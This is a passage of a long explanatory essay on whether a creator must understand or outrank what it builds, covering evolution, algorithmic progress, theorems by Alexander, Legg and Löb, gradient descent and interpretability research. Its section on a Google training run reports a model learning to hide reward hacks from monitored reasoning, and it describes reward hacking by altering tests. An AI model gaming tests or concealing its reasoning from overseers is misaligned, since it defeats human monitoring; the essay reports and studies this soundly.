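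The argument is weaker if something other than intelligence was holding humans back. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so what they lacked may have been a stable climate, a larger population or more accumulated knowledge. If intelligence had kept rising by a point every 20,000 years during that time, humans would have ended up about 15 points above the minimum.

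Even if Bostrom is right, the building threshold may be much higher than the threshold for civilization, so a species that can only just run a civilization might never create a superintelligence. But by similar reasoning, a species that becomes more capable gradually will be only just able to build a superintelligence when it first can. If the safety threshold is noticeably higher than the building threshold, the species will be below it at that point.

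In Philosophy Now, James Miles takes the opposite view, that humans are near the top of the scale of intelligence. He argues that natural selection keeps intelligence low in other animals because cleverer primates are better at cheating, so they can live together only in small groups. Humans somehow escaped this limit and began to cooperate in groups of thousands. Once culture rather than genes held those groups together, natural selection had nothing left to act on and intelligence stopped rising. Miles concludes that the same would happen to any other species that got this far, so intelligent aliens should have an average IQ of about 100.

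Miles's and Bostrom's views both fit the idea that intelligence stops evolving much around the time civilization begins. If that explains the current level of human intelligence, then that level is where evolution stopped, and much higher intelligence may be possible. Miles argues for a limit on what natural selection can produce, but engineers don't have to rely on natural selection.

Natural selection also probably did not stop. Since farming began, for example, many populations that keep dairy animals have evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

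### A threshold that falls

Even if humans are not intelligent enough to build a superintelligence now, the level of intelligence required may fall to theirs. Students now use calculus to solve problems that most of the best mathematicians of the early seventeenth century could not solve. The students are not more intelligent than those mathematicians, but Newton and Leibniz have already done the hardest part, which was developing calculus.

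The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, according to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* He called this "Moore's Law for Mad Science", after Gordon Moore's prediction about the growing number of transistors on a computer chip. At that rate, a task that now takes an IQ of 160 would take an IQ of only 100 in 90 years. Nobody has measured such a rate, and there is no reason to expect it to be steady, but the required IQ is probably falling.

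A related question is how quickly the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements in algorithms reduce this computation about sixfold each year. The paper places 179 AI models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. A model whose ability matches a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent on it, and a more capable model should score higher.

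If the computation needed to train a system of a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, it falls by a factor of 216 over three years. Matching a system that takes $100 million of computation to train today would then take about $463,000, even if computers did not get any cheaper.

Other estimates differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues found a threefold reduction each year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

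| Estimate | Reduction each year | Reduction after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 216,000-fold |

The earlier paper covered only the main stage of training, while MIRI's figures include the further training that follows it. MIRI's figures also measure how little computation a later developer needs to match an ability someone else has already reached. They may overstate general progress because they depend heavily on a few models that used an unusually large amount of computation for what they could do.

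Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders have probably underestimated how efficient the models are.

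Not everyone can benefit equally from these savings. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The building threshold could therefore fall quickly for a large company and slowly for a hobbyist.

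These figures bear on the building threshold because computation can partly replace insight. If 216 training runs now cost what one used to, a developer can try 216 designs without knowing in advance which will work. None of the figures measures how much intelligence a developer needs.

There may still be some problem that more computation and trial and error cannot solve. If so, the threshold might stop falling before it reaches the human level. A defender of the human form has to show that such a problem exists before concluding, from the claim that humans cannot build a superintelligence now, that they never will.

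## Proofs that a creator outranks what it creates

A mathematical proof could show that such a problem exists. Several theorems seem to limit what a creator can create, and one comes very close to the ability argument. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that when one machine creates another under certain conditions, the creator always ranks higher on a particular scale of intelligence. Alexander's earlier *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* contains the full formal proof.

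### Programs that print programs

Alexander reasons that if humans can write an AI at least as smart as themselves, that AI should be able to write AIs too. "A program that prints programs" does not capture this ability, because the printed programs might do nothing. "A program that prints programs that print programs" has the same problem one generation later. Alexander therefore defines a whole set of programs at once: the smallest set such that a program belongs to it if everything the program prints belongs to it.

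Three of its members are very short:

```
P0:   End
P1:   Print('End')
P2:   Print('Print('End')')
```

P0 stops without printing anything, so none of its outputs can fail to belong. P1 prints P0, and P2 prints P1. A program's rank is the smallest number greater than the ranks of everything it prints, so P0 has rank 0, P1 has rank 1 and P2 has rank 2.

A short loop prints all the programs in this series:

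```
Let X = 'End';
While(True) {
   Print(X);
   X = "Print('" + X + "')";
}
```

The loop prints P0, wraps it in another print instruction to get P1, prints that, and continues forever, so its rank must be greater than every whole number. Ordinals are numbers that continue counting past all the whole numbers. The first ordinal after the whole numbers is ω (omega), which is the loop's rank. A program that prints only the loop has rank ω + 1, and more elaborate programs have ranks of ω·2, ω² and far higher. A program that prints a copy of itself has no rank, because its rank would have to be greater than itself.

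A decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, though an increasing one can go on forever. A sequence that starts at ω can step down to any whole number, but if it steps down to a trillion, it has at most a trillion steps left.

### Why the creator ranks higher

Alexander uses these programs to measure the intelligence of an idealized machine. Suppose the machine spends eternity listing every program it knows is in the set. The machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs on its list. Reaching a higher ordinal takes some intelligence, because the machine has to notice the pattern in its earlier programs and invent a way to go beyond it. No machine can reach every rank.

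The theorem concerns two truthful machines, which means that everything they know is true. If X creates Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X has a higher rank than Y. The proof has five steps:

1. Y could spend eternity listing the programs it knows to be in the set. Call this list L.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints exactly L. X does not have to run P.
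3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on L is in the set. Therefore X knows that P is in the set too.
4. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything on L. This is also the definition of Y's rank, so P and Y have the same rank.
5. X's rank is greater than the rank of any program that X knows to be in the set. P is one of these, so X's rank is greater than Y's.

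For example, suppose Y recognizes only the programs P0, P1, P2 and so on, which gives Y rank ω. X can write a program that prints everything on Y's list, and this program also has rank ω. X recognizes this program, so X's rank is at least ω + 1.

If X₁ creates X₂, X₂ creates X₃ and so on, with each machine working alone and knowing the code and truthfulness of the next, the line must end after a finite number of machines, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no organism can fertilize itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another.

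Some obvious ways around the theorem fail. If X chooses at random among several designs and knows that the result will be truthful, then X must know that every design is truthful, so they all rank below X. A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, which would have the same rank. But the logician William Reinhardt showed that an idealized machine that knows its own code cannot also know that it is truthful, so it cannot know that its copy is truthful.

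Two creators, X and X′, can avoid the limit if each writes half of Y's code and keeps it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y without knowing all of its code, so the theorem does not apply and Y may rank above both of them. Y still ranks below any single machine that created both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs.

Strangely, X's ignorance of the code helps Y outrank it. If someone later shows X the missing half, X can write the program P, and its rank rises above Y's even though Y is exactly as capable as before. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine creating something that outranks the machine as it was before. It implies that a machine that fully understands and trusts its creation will end up with the higher rank, partly because of what it has learned about the creation.

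### Do real developers meet the conditions?

The developers of an AI model have its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and the program that runs them. They know its code in the sense that matters for the proof, since they could write a program that prints whatever the model would list. But an automatic training process sets the weights, and someone can have all of them without knowing what the model will do. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* quotes the logician Kurt Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", which is therefore not true of AI developers.

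Developers also do not know that their models are truthful. Current models sometimes state falsehoods, including mathematical ones. Even if a model had never made a mathematical mistake, its developers would still have to know that it never would. The theorem implies that a creator who knows the code of a machine that ranks at least as high as itself cannot know that the machine is truthful.

The theorem also assumes that the machines know everything that follows from what they know. Turing, in his reply to Lovelace, denied that real minds do this. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so under this assumption a person who held two contradictory beliefs would believe every statement.

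Finally, rank is a narrow measure of intelligence. Alexander accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at naming ordinals. Y could also do better than X at tasks with a time limit because it is faster, perhaps so much faster that X could never simulate it. Later generations might seem more and more capable while their mathematical knowledge declined. Y could therefore be far more capable than X at nearly every intellectual task and still have the lower rank. That would make Y a superintelligence relative to X, which the universal form of the ability argument rules out.

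### How complex an output can be

Algorithmic information theory seems to offer a more general limit. It defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

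Suppose a program *p* reads some data *d* and prints *y*. The program and the data together already describe *y*, so

K(*y*) ≤ |*p*| + |*d*| + *c*

Here K is complexity, the vertical bars stand for length, and *c* is a small constant for the instructions that join the two. A program cannot print something much more complex than itself and its data combined, however long it runs. If a creator is a program, its creation cannot be much more complex than the creator and everything the creator has read combined.

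This would support the ability argument if greater ability always required greater complexity, but it does not. A program for noughts and crosses can be very short and still play perfectly. To choose a move, it tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on until every line of play ends. It scores a finished game from the point of view of the player who would move next, as −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. (That player cannot have won, because the opponent moved last.) It then works backwards with a single rule, in which *s* is a position and *s′* is any position that one move can lead to:

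V(*s*) = the largest value of −V(*s′*)

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. There are at most 362,880 orders for filling the nine squares, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

The person who writes this program needs to know only the rules, and may be a poor player who regularly loses to it. The program could also print a table of the best move for each of the 4,520 positions in which the game is not over. The table would be far longer than the program, but its complexity would be low because the short program generates it. The information bound holds here, but it does not limit how well the program plays.

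The same method would play perfect chess if the programmer put in the rules of chess, but no computer could finish the search. The chess program lacks computing time, and the bound doesn't depend on time. Complexity doesn't guarantee ability either. The record of a million coin tosses is much more complex than the noughts and crosses program, but it can't do anything.

The bound is also looser than it may seem, because the data can be very large. Someone who connects a program to a library adds the whole library to the right-hand side, even if they have read none of it.

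### Powerful predictors are complex

For some abilities, more power does require more complexity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved this for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it can use as much data, time and memory as it needs.

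The theorem is that for every number *n*, any predictor *p* that can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most *n* satisfies

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets entirely wrong, because each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the predictor guesses 0, 1, 1, the sequence begins 1, 0, 0. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*, this one must have a complexity greater than *n*, so the predictor must be at least nearly as complex.

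Together with the information bound, this does limit what a creator can build. A simple creator with no outside data cannot produce a predictor that learns every sequence up to a high complexity. But the limit has little practical force, because the requirement covers every computable sequence, including sequences that take an absurdly long time to compute. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program eventually produces each *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth symbol, that allows about 10³⁰ steps. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones that nobody could generate in practice. (The short predictor is hopelessly slow too, but the theorem is about complexity, and speed doesn't count.)

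Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros after some point, even if it starts with a billion random symbols.

Legg's other main theorem is that in any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a number *m* such that for every *n* above *m*, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. If there were such a proof for a very large *n*, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. The program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. The predictor's complexity would then be low, but the first theorem requires it to be at least about *n*.

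For reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, Legg puts *m* at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Predictors more powerful than this exist, and someone could have one without being able to prove what it can do. He concludes that beyond some point, researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

### Can a machine leave its class?

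The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord bases a different argument on what computers can compute. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and it can run any ordinary program. Turing proved that there are problems no Turing machine can solve, such as telling, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Bringsjord puts Turing machines in a class called M2 and imagines a class of more powerful machines, M3, that could solve such problems. He argues that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3, so ordinary AI can never lead to a superintelligence. He also argues that humans are in M3 and AI is restricted to M2, so AI will never even reach the human level.

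Chalmers replies that M2 covers a huge range of intelligence. If humans are in that class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. A superintelligence could be in M2 too. Bringsjord himself accepts that there will probably be machines with far more information and processing power than people have, though he denies that this would be fundamentally new. Such machines might well be superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

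The claim that M2 cannot create M3 holds for a computer that has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. But Chalmers argues that if nature contains processes no computer can simulate, an AI with control of physical equipment might assemble a machine that uses them. The same point applies to Bringsjord's claim about humans. If human brains do something that no Turing machine can, they presumably do it through a natural process that engineers might also use.

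M3 may be empty. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that physical processes almost certainly cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. As far as anyone knows, everything physical obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. If this is right, humans and AI are in the same class. William Rapaport writes in *Will AI Succeed?* that nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that any part of human thinking is impossible to compute.

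### Proving that a machine is trustworthy

People who think that human minds exceed all machines often appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Krajewski explains in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?* that, by the first theorem, every consistent theory of a suitable kind has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The second theorem shows that a formal statement of the theory's own consistency is one such sentence. Humans seem able to see that these sentences are true, but only if they know that the theory is consistent, and they may not know that about a theory as powerful as their own mathematical thinking.

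Gödel was more cautious than many who cite him. According to the logician Hao Wang, he thought that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by observation, but that they could not prove it was equal, or even that it produced only correct theorems about numbers. If people found such a machine by experiment, they would have created a mathematical equal without being able to verify it, which would be a counterexample to the idea that people can create only what they can fully understand.

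Proof matters more when a machine must decide whether to trust its successor. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is good, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The AI cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, especially if the successor is more intelligent. It could instead try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

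Löb's theorem prevents an AI from fully trusting the proofs of a successor that uses the same formal system. The theorem shows that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of A, then A is true", it can already prove A. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system can prove that all its proofs are correct. The AI can safely trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor can then trust only an even weaker one. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. As in Alexander's result, the demand for certainty makes each generation weaker in some respect than the last.

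*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but solve only part of the underlying puzzle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the obstacle makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and offers two alternatives that remain consistent.

People routinely trust machines without proofs of this kind. The builders of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, could not predict its moves. If they could, they could have played as well as it did. But as the Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. This confidence is much harder to gain when a system's makers do not understand its methods and aims.

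### What a check can catch

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical self-improving system, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check on such changes can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any given check, a program can run the check on itself, then perform well if the check rejects it and badly if the check accepts it.

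A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is good, like the Gödel machine, never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin still sees promise in requiring proofs, because they could guarantee some properties of a system even as it changes itself. Fox cautions that undecidability results do not automatically apply to every trait people might want in a machine, so it may be possible to verify some of them.

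Checks work better when they test only what a program does within a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a search through a finite number of proposed updates can then always find one that raises the test score, if there is one. But a series of these updates can make the program worse. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough to pass the test on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates it scores 5 out of 10, but it can now solve only five of the tasks at any speed. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

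Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe one such system, a coding agent that edits its own code and estimates a version's potential from how well that version's descendants perform. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. The theorems also do not cover checks that consult a human.

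Limits on what a creator can prove about a machine prevent it from building the machine only if it refuses to build anything it cannot verify. A less careful creator can try many designs, keep the ones that do well on tests and end up with a machine far more capable than itself, without knowing whether the machine is truthful or shares its aims. These theorems are therefore much better evidence that a creator needs high intelligence to build a superintelligence safely than that it needs high intelligence to build one at all.

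## Building a machine without understanding it

AI companies already build machines whose workings they cannot fully explain. The ability argument's first premise is that a maker must supply or fully understand a mind's intelligence, so anyone who defends it has to explain how these companies can build such machines.

### What developers decide

The developers of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make four main decisions:

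- The architecture is the layout of the network, including how many weights it has and what arithmetic combines them with the input.
- The data is what the network learns from, such as web pages, books, code and practice problems.
- The objective is a score. For most of training, it measures how well the network predicts the next word of a text. Later it may measure whether the network's code passes a test, or whether people like its answers.
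- The update rule determines how the weights change after each batch of data.

None of these decisions includes a method for translating a sentence or finding a bug in a program. The network's procedures for doing such things emerge during training, and they can be ones a programmer would be unlikely to think of. A neuron is a small unit in the network that computes one number from its inputs and passes it on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel.

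Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, calls AI models "grown, not coded". The comparison is roughly right, although developers can repeat a training run with one thing changed, while a gardener cannot regrow the same plant that way. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, wants to steer what the networks learn during training but does not plan to write them by hand.

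### Gradient descent with one weight

Gradient descent is the usual basis for the update rule. Suppose an engineer wants a program to convert yards to feet but doesn't know how many feet are in a yard. The program multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The engineer has one example, a plank that is 2 yards, or 6 feet, long. The weight starts at 1, so the program's first answer is 2 feet, which is 4 feet too low.

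The objective is to make the squared error as small as possible:

L = (2*w* − 6)²

When *w* is 1, L is 16. Calculus gives the slope of L, which is how fast the error changes as *w* increases:

slope = 4(2*w* − 6)

At the start, the slope is −16. It is negative, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. The update rule moves *w* a small distance in that direction:

new *w* = *w* − 0.05 × slope

The number 0.05 is the learning rate, which the engineer chooses. The first update adds 0.8 to *w*, and the program then repeats the calculation from the new value.

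| Updates so far | *w* | Answer for 2 yards | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |
| 10 | 2.988 | 5.976 | 0.0006 | −0.10 |

After ten updates the program converts yards to feet almost perfectly, for planks of any length. The engineer needed one correct example and a way to calculate the slope, but never had to know that a yard is 3 feet.

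In this case the engineer can look at *w* afterwards and learn the rule, but this is harder with a second weight. Suppose the program multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. It will be correct if *a* and *b* are 1 and 3, or 2 and 1.5, or 30 and 0.1. Gradient descent will find one such pair, depending on where the weights started, and neither number by itself represents the number of feet in a yard.

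A large language model has billions of weights. During most of its training, it reads a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the error is 1.39, and if it was 0.5, the error is 0.69. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network and calculates a slope for every weight. Each weight *wᵢ* moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

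new *wᵢ* = *wᵢ* − learning rate × slope for *wᵢ*

The computer applies the same rule as before over trillions of words, with some refinements that make it faster and more stable. Each slope depends on the current values of the other weights, so the weights develop together, as *a* and *b* did. Nobody inspects the resulting weights one by one, which would take nearly 32 years for a billion weights at one per second.

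### Four kinds of understanding

Whether developers understand what they build depends on whether we mean the training process, the mechanism inside the finished system, what the system will do, or why the method works at all. The engineer with the plank understands all four, while the developers of a large language model fully understand only one.

| What someone might understand | Yards-to-feet program | Large language model |
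|---|---|---|
| The training process | Yes | Yes |
| The finished mechanism | Yes, it multiplies by 3 | Only in part |
| What the system will do | Yes, for any length | Fairly well on average, much less well in a new case |
| Why the method works | Yes, each update removes 40 percent of the remaining error | Only in part |

Developers can be very good at predicting a model's average error. According to its technical report (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But the average error doesn't show which new abilities a model will have. Elhage and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), observed that people routinely find unknown capabilities, including harmful ones, in large models years after training.

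Theory is also incomplete. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, which the networks could only memorize, and they did. The same networks could have memorized the correct labels too, but when trained on those, they learned something that also worked on new pictures. The standard theory at the time did not explain why. Researchers have made progress since, but CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what the computations inside a network consist of.

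### A penalty that taught silence

A training run at Google shows how a developer can understand each update and still get an unwanted result. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might change a test so that its faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

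Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. By the end, hacking-related words had become 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with hacking had become 26 percent more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

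A model can avoid a penalty for discussing shortcuts either by not taking them or by not discussing them. The shortcuts still earned a high score on the task, so training favoured taking them without discussing them.

This outcome was foreseeable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, and Google says it does not penalize its models' written reasoning, partly to avoid this effect. The developers knew of the danger, but the penalty affected text they had not meant to penalize.

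Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that predictions about which traits training will strengthen still rest mostly on qualitative arguments. It proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common. If the method works well, developers might be able to detect an unwanted pressure before it has much effect.

### What researchers can see inside

Interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. Early researchers looked at single neurons and found many that responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If this is correct, researchers cannot learn much from a neuron until they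 train a second model to separate the concepts.

Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped make the original case for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that on the new account the puzzling neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to detect unrelated things because they first detected one thing and then came to detect related ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

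Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The new figures come from a preliminary audit and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

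Part of the improvement was accidental. Researchers could originally interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Engineers later changed the architecture of such networks to help their deep layers learn, and with those changes Cammarata can easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer.

More systematic tests support the claim that single neurons are worth studying. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.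 Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of a fellowship at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Facts are more spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Larger models may still be harder to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needs per word to keep the rise in error to 2.9 percent. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5 percent compared with 37.9 percent, but about twenty times as many neurons. A researcher tracing one prediction therefore has far more to follow in the larger model. testingthewaters adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the new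 methods work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

Other researchers are much less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can look up every word in a long contract and still not see what its clauses allow together.

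Partial understanding is already useful. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in a model. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, seem only to hide it. A developer who relied on those methods could wrongly believe the knowledge was gone.

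Two leading companies have turned away from trying to understand their models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers can learn less from what a model writes and have more need to see what happens inside it.

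The timing of this research matters more to the ability argument than its success. The Qwen models could already write essays and computer programs when Cammarata and Tigges began to label their neurons. Even if every neuron turns out to have a clear meaning, the developers did not need to know those meanings to build the models. The models lacked this understanding too. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. Both the developers and the models had what Dennett calls competence without comprehension.

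### How people found the training process

A defender of the ability argument can reply that even if developers don't have to understand the finished network, someone still has to find a training process good enough to produce it, and finding one for a superintelligence may take more intelligence than people have. Yang (2026) gives some support to this view in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, which names three ways human creators limit what AI systems can do. One is that training uses only the algorithms that human researchers can discover and explore.

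The reply is right that someone has to invent a training process. Backpropagation, for example, needs calculus and computers. But people can find a good process by trial and error as well as by theory, and trial and error takes less insight.

An engineer who works out the mathematics of the yards-to-feet program will find that each update multiplies the remaining error in *w* by 1 − 8*r*, where *r* is the learning rate. A rate of 0.125 therefore gives the exact answer in one update, and any rate above 0.25 makes the error grow. An engineer who can't do this calculation can still try rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. After ten updates, *w* is 2.13 with a rate of 0.01, 3.00 with 0.1 and −54.9 with 0.3, so the engineer keeps 0.1. Nobody has an exact formula like this for a network with billions of weights. Developers use theory as a guide, try many settings on small models and hope that the best ones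 also work on large models.

They have found parts of the architecture in the same way. Noam Shazeer, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), tried several new formulas for the neurons of a language model and reported that some did better than the standard ones. He offered no explanation and attributed their success "to divine benevolence". The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied uses one of those formulas, SwiGLU.

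Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by reward, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years, AI researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better. In chess, many researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes once networks could learn better ones.

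This history counts against the idea that makers must put their own understanding of a task into the machine. It is weaker evidence against the need for intelligence in general, because people had to invent the search and learning methods too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in a reply called *A Better Lesson* (2019). For instance, people deliberately designed the networks that succeeded at vision to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, and other people chose and labelled the training pictures. Sutton's essay is also a short argument from selected cases, and nobody has measured how much of the field's progress came from theory and how much from trial.

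Still, the knowledge Brooks describes is far less than a full understanding of vision. A researcher can see that a cat is still a cat on the left side of a picture without being able to explain how people recognize one. If a superintelligence requires only more insights of that size and a lot of testing, its makers need much less intelligence than they would to design its mind.

AI systems can also do some of the testing. Yang reports that they can search through more configurations of a learning algorithm than researchers could explore by hand. Yang calls the dissertation's results a small step, and people still chose the search's goal. But if researchers are limited only by how many possibilities they can try, a machine less intelligent than they are could help them get past that limit.

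## How a machine can surpass the people it learned from

Someone who accepts that developers can build networks without understanding them may still doubt that a network can surpass the people it learned from. A language model spends most of its training predicting text that people wrote. If it only ever sees human work, it seems able to match that work at best, a limit referred to here as the imitation ceiling.

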